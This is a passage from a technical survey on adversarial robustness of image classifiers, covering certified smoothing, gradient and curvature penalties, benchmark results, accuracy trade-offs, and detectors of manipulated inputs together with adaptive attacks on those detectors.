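For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. A flat boundary would be the same distance away if the noise crossed it 10% of the time. Ford and colleagues applied this relation to ordinary networks, where it holds only if the boundary is flat, but the radius is guaranteed for the smoothed classifier.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the two probabilities are estimated from samples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.2\sigma$. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, so the paper doesn't use the same noise level for every image.

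Many recent systems remove the added noise with a diffusion model before classifying. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the errors this denoising introduces, and reports gains in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 2.7% at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 3.8% at 1.00. The main drawback is still the amount of computation. Hu and colleagues note that most studies certify at most 1,000 test images because each one takes thousands of forward passes or more. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by using a local linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise.

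### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives deterministic certified accuracies from Hu and colleagues. BRONet, from 2025, is the strongest earlier network in most of their comparisons. The training data for the two CIFAR-10 networks and the ImageNet version of BRONet also included images generated by diffusion models.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | L2 radius 36/255 | L2 radius 72/255 | L2 radius 108/255 | L2 radius 1 |
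|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026), trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026), trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

Training LipNeXt for the larger radius on ImageNet lowered its clean accuracy by 16 percentage points. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

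These radii are small. The figure 36/255 is the L2 length of the whole perturbation, 0.141, not a limit on each pixel. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about two thirds of one brightness step per colour value. To cover every perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a certificate would need an L2 radius of 1.74. Smoothing nevertheless produces some of its best L-infinity certificates by converting L2 radii in this way, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

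The certified figures can't be compared with the robust accuracy of about 67% that Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, because the certificates cover L2 perturbations and the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 must lie between the certified 81.7% and the clean 92.7%. Attacking LipNeXt with L2 perturbations up to that radius could lower the upper bound.

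## Reducing sensitivity through training, and what it costs

Adversarial training and gradient penalties minimise almost the same quantity when the allowed perturbations are small. Adversarial training uses perturbed images, while the gradient penalty method uses ordinary images and adds a term to the loss that grows with sensitivity.

### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss $L$ that an attack can find within the perturbation budget. Suppose the loss is linear over that region, so that $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x) \cdot \delta$. As in the first-order distance rule, the most that a linear function can then change is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of its gradient. For an L-infinity budget the dual norm is L1, so

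$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert_1.$$

To first order, training on the worst perturbation within an L∞ budget of $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the input gradient to the loss. For an L2 budget, the penalty uses the L2 norm instead.

The approximation can fail even when the margin is linear, because the loss is curved. In the earlier two-pixel example with the margin $2a + 3b = 2.6$, the loss is 0.072 and the L1 norm of its gradient is 0.346.

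| Budget | Loss predicted by the gradient | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.287 |
| 0.6 | 0.279 | 0.913 |

Multiplying the logits by ten makes the predicted loss at a budget of 0.6 practically zero, while the true loss is 4.02. A network can thus reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary. Adversarial training doesn't reward this, because it computes the loss at the perturbed image. The prediction can also fail because the margin changes nonlinearly within the budget, which is how catastrophic overfitting makes one-step adversarial training fail.

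### Early gradient and Jacobian penalties

Minimising a gradient penalty requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights, which we can compute by backpropagating through the backward pass. Drucker and LeCun used this "double backpropagation" in 1992 to improve generalisation, and Ross and Doshi-Velez applied gradient penalties to adversarial robustness in 2017.

A Jacobian penalty adds the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ of the logits' Jacobian to the loss. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per logit, but a random combination of the logits gives an unbiased estimate in a single pass. In the two-pixel example, the Jacobian has rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, and its squared norm is 15. Adding the rows gives $(4, -1)$, whose squared length is 17, and subtracting them gives $(2, 3)$, whose squared length is 13, so choosing between them at random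 gives 15 on average.

A network can reduce the Jacobian penalty by scaling its logits down, whereas it can reduce the loss gradient on correctly classified inputs by scaling them up. Neither rescaling changes the predicted class. The Jacobian penalty also penalises changes that all the logits share, which can't alter the predicted class either. Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty on Lyapunov exponents is a similar kind of penalty.

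For years, gradient penalties seemed much weaker than adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) list seven earlier studies of these penalties and conclude that none achieved competitive robustness on ImageNet.

### Penalising curvature

One possible reason for the weakness was that a gradient measured at the image doesn't limit the gradient further away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approached this by asking what adversarial training does to the shape of the loss. They took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more passes through the data on DeepFool examples. The eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input fell sharply. (The decision boundary flattened as well.)

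After the additional training, simple attacks worked almost as well as complicated ones. At a budget of 4/255, the retrained network classified 61.0% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method and 56.9% under 20 steps of PGD. The original network's figures were 38.0% and 0.2%.

To explain why curvature matters, they approximated the loss by a quadratic function. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to change the class, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The smallest L2 perturbation that changes the class then has a length of at least

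$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}} - 1\right).$$

If $c$ and the gradient's length are both 1, this distance is 1 with no curvature and 0.5 with $\nu = 4$. The formula has the same form as the curvature certificate of Entesari and colleagues, but $\nu$ measures curvature only at the image, so the formula guarantees nothing further away. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between these two directions was 0.43 before training on adversarial examples and 0.90 after.

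Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a short step:

$$\lVert \nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x) \rVert^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x)}{\lVert \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x) \rVert_2}.$$

CURE penalises curvature only along the direction of the gradient's signs, where the loss tends to curve strongly, because penalising it in every direction would take far too many passes. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack in adversarial training. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

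| Network | Test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The WideResNet classified 44.5% of images correctly under a gradient-free attack, more than under PGD, so there was no sign of gradient masking. However, the evaluation predates AutoAttack.

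The paper gives a step length of $h = 1.5$ for pixel values from 0 to 255, which seems too small for its stated aim of measuring curvature at a larger scale, because it would move each value in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.03 of a brightness step. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same $h$ would be close to 1.74, the longest change that the budget allows. Anyone reusing the method should check which scale the code uses.

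Penalising curvature while training for a low loss also limits the gradient. The loss can't be negative, so if it equals $L$ at an image and its curvature is at most $M$ in the surrounding region, its slope at the image can't exceed $\sqrt{2ML}$. A steeper slope would take the loss below zero a short distance downhill. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity for adversarial examples, and a linear function with a steep slope is vulnerable, but this limit on the slope makes a more linear loss safer. The limit also makes it hard to attribute CURE's robustness to low curvature alone.

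### Penalising departures from linearity

Local linearity regularisation, which Qin, Martens and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \nabla L(x)\cdot\delta \right|.$$

The worst-case loss is at most $L(x) + \epsilon\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert_1 + \gamma(x)$, so keeping all three terms small limits how high an attacker can push the loss within the budget. Finding the maximum still takes an iterative search, and each step needs an input gradient. The method saves computation by taking fewer steps than adversarial training, as Johnson and Rim (2026) point out in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*.

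In 2023, Rocamora and colleagues replaced the search with random points. Their penalty compares the loss at a random mixture of two random perturbations within the budget with the same mixture of the two perturbations' losses. The difference is zero if the loss is linear. Computing it takes three evaluations of the loss and no input gradients, but random points seldom lie along the few directions an attacker would choose. The penalty was meant to stabilise one-step adversarial training rather than replace it.

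### Gradient penalties on a vision transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain gradient penalty and tried it on a Swin transformer, an image network with smooth activation functions. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 100 more passes through the data, without showing it any perturbed images. Their loss was

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert_1,$$

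with $\epsilon = 4/255$. Dividing by $\sigma = 0.225$, the standard deviation used to normalise the pixels, expresses the budget in the network's input units. The gradient term has 1.5 times the weight of the ordinary loss, so to first order this is adversarial training at a budget of 6/255. The extra weight may partly make up for the linear approximation's tendency to underestimate the worst-case loss.

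The table compares the result with adversarial training on three-step PGD. The last three columns give robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, and nearly all of it at smaller budgets. It takes five passes through the network per batch (1.85 seconds on eight V100 processors), compared with eight for adversarial training (2.94 seconds) and two for ordinary training (0.75 seconds). Increasing the penalty's weight raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

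The result passed several checks for gradient masking. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Accuracy was 63.6% on adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under a direct 100-step PGD attack. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget increased. The label smoothing used in training, which penalizes extreme confidence, may have helped close the logit-scaling loophole.

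#### Gradient norms of ordinary and robust networks

Adversarially trained networks had much smaller loss gradients than ordinary ones, by a factor of 53 for ResNet-50 and 104 for Swin-B.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Mean L1 norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.4% | 0.0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
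| Swin-B | Ordinary | 84.8% | 0.0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 86.1% | 0.0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

In the adversarially trained Swin-B, the mean gradient norm was 11 for images it still classified correctly after a ten-step PGD attack and 76 for the rest. This difference exaggerates how well the norm predicts an attack's success, because the network already misclassified more than half of the second group without an attack, and misclassified images tend to have large loss gradients.

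A network can also be vulnerable on images where its gradient is small. PGD failed to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 0.25% of the images. The mean gradient norm on those images was 0.03, lower than for any robust network, but AutoAttack still fooled the ResNet-50 on them.

#### Why the penalty failed with ReLU

To find out why earlier studies had disappointing results, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units of a ResNet-50 with smooth alternatives, either GELU or SiLU, and retrained each version with the same settings. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

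| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% / 30.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points or more with the penalty, but by less than 2 with adversarial training. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. The derivative of the penalty does not include these jumps, so a step that should reduce the penalty may increase it. Training also collapsed with a non-adaptive optimiser or a high initial learning rate, even in smooth networks, so these settings may have contributed to the earlier failures.

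#### What the gradient at the image misses

On unperturbed images, the two robust Swin transformers had the same mean L2 gradient norm, 0.31, and similar largest Hessian eigenvalues, which averaged 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The ordinary network had a mean gradient norm of 28.7, and its largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged about a million.

The difference appeared along the path of an attack, where the gradient, curvature and loss all rose faster in the network trained with the penalty. Rocamora and colleagues' linearity error, which samples points across the budget, was also more than twice as large for this network. Measurements at the image alone would therefore have missed a gap of 4.5 percentage points in robust accuracy. Penalising the gradient at adversarial images instead, in one additional pass starting from the adversarially trained network,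 gave 56.5% robust accuracy, slightly better than adversarial training alone.

#### Aligning gradients with edges

The robust networks' gradients were concentrated along image edges, where the ordinary network's were weaker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore trained a network to match the gradient of a likely class's logit to an edge map, without penalising the gradient's size. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy and 76.8% clean accuracy. This supports the idea behind structural gradient alignment, that where a network is sensitive matters as well as how strongly. But when they aligned the gradient's absolute values instead, the network learned gradients whose signs flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, and it was not robust.

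The study shows that gradient penalties can work on large datasets, at least for smooth networks, contrary to earlier belief. Adversarial training still gives higher robust accuracy when compute allows. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where a PreActResNet-18 reached 39.6% robust accuracy with the penalty and 42.1% with three-step adversarial training at 8/255. These experiments all come from one group, so replication on other transformers would be useful.

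### Training against a few sensitive directions

Johnson and Rim try to avoid input gradients altogether. Their method starts from a way of writing a ReLU layer as a matrix. If $z$ contains the values entering the layer and $v$ is the negative part of $z$, rescaled to length 1, then the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^{\top})\,z.$$

For $z = (3, -4)$, the vector $v$ is $(0, -1)$ and the output is $(3, 0)$. Substituting this into every layer and multiplying out gives a fixed affine map plus a correction that depends on the image. With $L$ layers, the correction has rank at most $L - 1$, so it responds to at most $L - 1$ input directions, which can be computed from values already in the forward pass.

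These directions only approximate the network's steepest ones, because the formula gives the correct output at the image but the wrong slopes if several units are inactive. For $z = (-3, -4)$, a small change in $z$ leaves both ReLU outputs at zero, whereas the fixed matrix lets through any change perpendicular to $v$.

Johnson and Rim tested the directions on a small convolutional MNIST network that had seven of them. Removing the part of each AutoAttack perturbation that lay in these directions cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing the part that lay in seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%. The directions clearly matter, but some of the drop may come from shortening the perturbations, since one that barely crosses the boundary will fail after any substantial shortening.

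The training method computes how each layer's correction affects the logits, shifts the logits by a random multiple of that effect, and penalises any resulting change in the prediction. It recomputes the directions for every image. One pass through the data took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with L2 budgets as a fraction of the image's length.

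| Budget | Ordinary | Householder method | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

The ordinary network is still 98.6% accurate at a budget of 0.02, so there is little vulnerability to remove up to that point, where Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step adversarial training. The result at 0.10 is more informative. There, the method achieves about 80% of the improvement from three-step training. It does worse under L-infinity attacks, with 70.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, compared with 88.7% for 40-step training. It is unknown whether seven directions, or a few dozen, would be enough for photographs.

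### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network on each of RobustBench's four tracks, next to the best accuracy among ordinary networks.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network |
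|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies an adversarially trained network's features after training. The newest entries in Bunzel's comparison are also from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best current methods.

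Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how much more scale could achieve on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. To these results they fitted a formula for the loss,

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

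where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the images.

The formula suggested that the previous best network was too large for its training data, and a network with less than a third as many weights then did better with the same compute. The largest run reached 73.7% robust accuracy. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations. That is a very long extrapolation, to roughly a billion times the compute of the largest run. It also assumes the same training method, and a better one could change the curve.

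### The loss of clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. The Swin transformer above is probably the best-controlled comparison, because both versions started from the same weights. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 84.2% to 77.2%.

Bunzel compared each network on RobustBench with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of accuracy was 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, 7.6 with the L-infinity budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used only a similar architecture, and the ordinary networks were trained with different recipes. Counting only exact matches lowered the average loss on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points but hardly changed the other averages.

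Researchers disagree about whether this loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it can be inherent in the data. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network that gives up fragile but predictive features loses information about the class. Others have tried to reduce the loss with better training or by combining networks. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came within 4.3 points of the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. So part of the early loss came from the methods, but nobody has eliminated the loss on the harder datasets.

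### Sensitivity as a means of telling classes apart

A classifier has to respond to the differences between classes, so it can't be insensitive everywhere. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) applies this argument to the last layer. An ordinary last layer multiplies the features by a weight vector for each class. The alternative chooses the class whose centre is nearest to the features in Euclidean distance. Wang shows that a small change in the features usually causes a larger relative change in the ordinary logits than in the distances. In a ResNet-50, for example, the features were almost perpendicular to the weight vectors of the wrong classes, so those logits were close to zero and even a small change was relatively large.

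Relative change is a poor measure of vulnerability, though, because the predicted class depends on differences between logits. If a wrong class's logit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while the correct one stays at 5, nothing happens. The two kinds of last layer can also make identical decisions. For class centres $w_i$ and $w_j$ and features $z$,

$$\lVert z - w_j\rVert^2 - \lVert z - w_i\rVert^2 = 2z\cdot(w_i - w_j) + \lVert w_j\rVert^2 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2,$$

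which is a linear score with a constant. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from the features or weights that training produces, or from how well the attack works, and not from the distance rule itself.

Wang's experiments show a trade-off. Using plain distances on a robust ImageNet network lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. A version that mixes stored class centres with centres computed from the current batch raised it to 60.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same method raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with RobustBench results. The prediction for an image depends on the other images in its batch, and the method blocks gradients, so Wang had to design an attack that uses substitute networks. A stronger adaptive attack might remove some of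 the gain.

### Networks that respond too little

A network can also fail by not responding to a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss. Once a network uses enough of the evidence to predict the label, this loss does little to make it use the rest.

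Training for robustness can make a network more likely to miss changes that alter the correct answer. Suppose that a change of size 0.3 turns a handwritten 3 into something people read as an 8, and that a network provably keeps its answer for all changes up to size 0.5. The certificate is correct, but it guarantees that the network will still label the altered image a 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended networks.

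Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on networks with certificates in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes, within the certified budget, that altered the class human labellers assigned but not the network's prediction. They trace the problem to features that are predictive but too robust. For instance, if every 3 in a dataset had a thick black frame, a network could classify the 3s by the frame alone. It would be accurate and very hard to attack, but it would still classify the image as a 3 after someone had redrawn the digit as a different one.

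One reply is that this conflict comes from the budget, not from robustness itself. A fixed norm allows the same size of change to every image, although some images need a much smaller change than others before their meaning changes. Johnson and Rim make the related argument that the usual budgets now allow changes larger than the imperceptible ones originally intended. Smaller budgets, or a separate one for each image, would reduce the conflict. Jacobsen and colleagues instead propose changing the training objective so that the network is less able to ignore relevant content.

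In a human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that the team's best network got wrong under attack at the standard budget of 8/255. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled class, and in 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people got all the other test images right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%.

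The human figure is close to the 90% limit from the scaling formula, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The figure comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on a more robust network might produce more images that confuse people. In the same study, ambiguous images explain only 28% of the network's errors. Leaving them out raises its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so about a fifth of the remaining images still fool the network although people can recognise them.

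## Detecting manipulated inputs by their local sensitivity

A defender can try to recognise manipulated inputs and reject them instead of making the network less sensitive. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just across the decision boundary, so the manipulated input lies very close to the region of the correct class. Few clean images are this close to a decision boundary. A detector measures how the network behaves around an input and flags the input if that behaviour is unusual.

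### Calibration, testing and base rates

Building a detector takes four steps:

1. Choose a local statistic that does not require knowing the correct class.
2. Compute it for clean inputs that played no part in training, and set a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 clean images and a rate of 5%, the threshold lies just below the 50th highest score.
3. Keep the threshold fixed and measure the share of manipulated inputs above it.
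4. Repeat the test with an attacker who knows the detector and tries to fool it and the classifier together.

Many studies report only the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even if the detection rate is poor at the few thresholds with a tolerable false-alarm rate.

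Because most inputs are clean, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 manipulated ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1.8% of the flagged inputs are manipulated. For half of them to be manipulated, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. A detector with a 5% rate can still be useful for choosing which inputs get a check that requires more computation, but blocking everything it flags would mostly affect honest users.

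Attackers can also try more than once. If each adversarial example has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, seven attempts give a better than even chance that at least one gets through.

### The direction in which the boundary bends

The curvature detector of Fawzi and colleagues uses the excess of strongly negative principal curvatures that they found near clean images. Its statistic is the average of the principal curvatures $\kappa_i$ in $d$ input dimensions:

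$$\bar\kappa = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d-1}\kappa_i.$$

The sign of this average changes when an input crosses the boundary. For the earlier circular boundary with the margin $4 - a^2 - b^2$, the curvature is −0.5 for an image inside the circle. If an attacker pushes the image just outside, the network predicts the other class, the margin becomes $a^2 + b^2 - 4$, and the curvature is 0.5. But a clean image just outside the circle would also have a curvature of 0.5, so the detector can only work if clean images of both classes mostly lie near parts of the boundary that bend the same way when seen from their own side.

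Computing every principal curvature would take too long for large images. The method instead picks random directions, measures the curvature along each with a Hessian-vector product at the image itself, and averages the results over directions and rival classes. For a ReLU network such as VGG-19, the method has to use differences between gradients instead of the Hessian.

On CIFAR-10, the sign alone correctly identified 97% of the original images and 96% of the DeepFool examples for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. (The paper's text and table give opposite signs for the original images.) On ImageNet, the detector was over 95% accurate for GoogLeNet with the best threshold. It also correctly predicted the original class of 92% of the perturbed images for GoogLeNet and 74% for VGG-19. The detector needs no adversarial examples for training.

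Detection became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as long, because the statistic describes only the input's immediate surroundings. They did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

### The response to added noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to an image many times and measure the average change in the logits. For an image that the network assigns to class $y$, let $f_{y,z}$ be the logit of another class $z$ minus the logit of $y$. The statistic is

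$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x)\right] - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}},$$

where $\eta$ is the noise, and $\mu_{y,z}$ and $\sigma_{y,z}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change for clean images. The detector flags the image if the statistic exceeds its threshold for any class $z$. The idea is that an adversarial perturbation fits one exact image, so noise partly undoes it and moves the logits back towards the correct class.

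If the logits were linear, the expected change would be zero. For Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $s$, the expected change is about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2$ times the trace of the Hessian of $f_{y,z}$. This test is therefore closely related to the curvature detector, but it needs only logits and also captures bends where linear pieces meet.

The test detected 99% of PGD adversarial examples with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, on both CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and ImageNet at 2/255. The detection rate was almost the same for 10 and 1,000 attack steps. Roth and colleagues concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

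A few months later, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) presented a way to bypass the test, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that PGD with a custom objective exposed the test's flaws. The statistic is an average of differentiable logits, so an attacker can estimate its gradient by averaging over noise, as with other random defences, and then search for a misclassified image that responds normally to noise. Standard PGD does not optimize for a normal response, so a high detection rate against it shows little about whether such an image exists. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, earlier critics held that the test relies on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

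### Distances to neighbouring examples

Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around an input. In $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows like $r^m$, so in high dimensions most of the nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. With distances $r_1$ to $r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

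An input's local intrinsic dimensionality can be estimated from the distances to its nearest neighbours. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma, Li and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher values, because a perturbation can move an image in any direction, including away from the lower-dimensional set that contains the clean images.

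The detector compares an input with a batch of 100 clean images and computes the estimate for each layer from that layer's activations, typically with 20 neighbours. A logistic regression then combines the layers' values. For a Carlini–Wagner-type optimisation attack, the AUC was 99.2% on MNIST and 98.9% on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method was harder to detect on CIFAR-10, where the AUC was 82.4%.

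Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added the estimate to the objective it minimised. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on at least 95.7% when it used only one. Yet Athalye and colleagues soon defeated this detector, and they class it among the defences with obfuscated gradients. Obfuscated gradients may be why the first adaptive attack failed, since an attacker who includes a statistic in the objective but has no useful gradient for it may do worse than one who ignores the statistic.

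### Fisher information as a warning sign

The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, described earlier as a robustness score, can also serve as a detection statistic.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, found that images with larger eigenvalues needed smaller adversarial perturbations. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the 20 largest eigenvalues. With ten classes, at most nine eigenvalues can be nonzero, so the rest add no information. Its detection AUC ranged from 93% to 99% across five attacks on MNIST, and from 80% to 99% on CIFAR-10. MNIST detectors trained on one attack usually scored above 90% on the others.

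Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, take the gradients with respect to the weights instead, and use statistics such as the trace of the Fisher information matrix. A large value means the input would change the network a lot if it were a training example. These statistics detected adversarial examples with an AUC of 92% to 94% on MNIST but only 77% to 79% on CIFAR-10. The network still classified 52.5% of the attacked MNIST images correctly, compared with 0.2% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 attack probably moved many images well past the decision boundary, where this kind of statistic becomes less informative. Neither study tested its detector against an attacker who knew about it.

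### Attacks that go deep into the wrong class

The earlier two-pixel example shows how an attacker can defeat the Fisher statistic by moving the input further past the decision boundary. The largest eigenvalue in that example is 13 times the product of the two class probabilities, so it shrinks as one of them approaches 1.

| Distance moved | Predicted class | Lead of the predicted class | Largest Fisher eigenvalue |
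|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 2.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.721 | On the boundary | 0 | 3.25 |
| 1.442 | Wrong | 2.6 | 0.84 |
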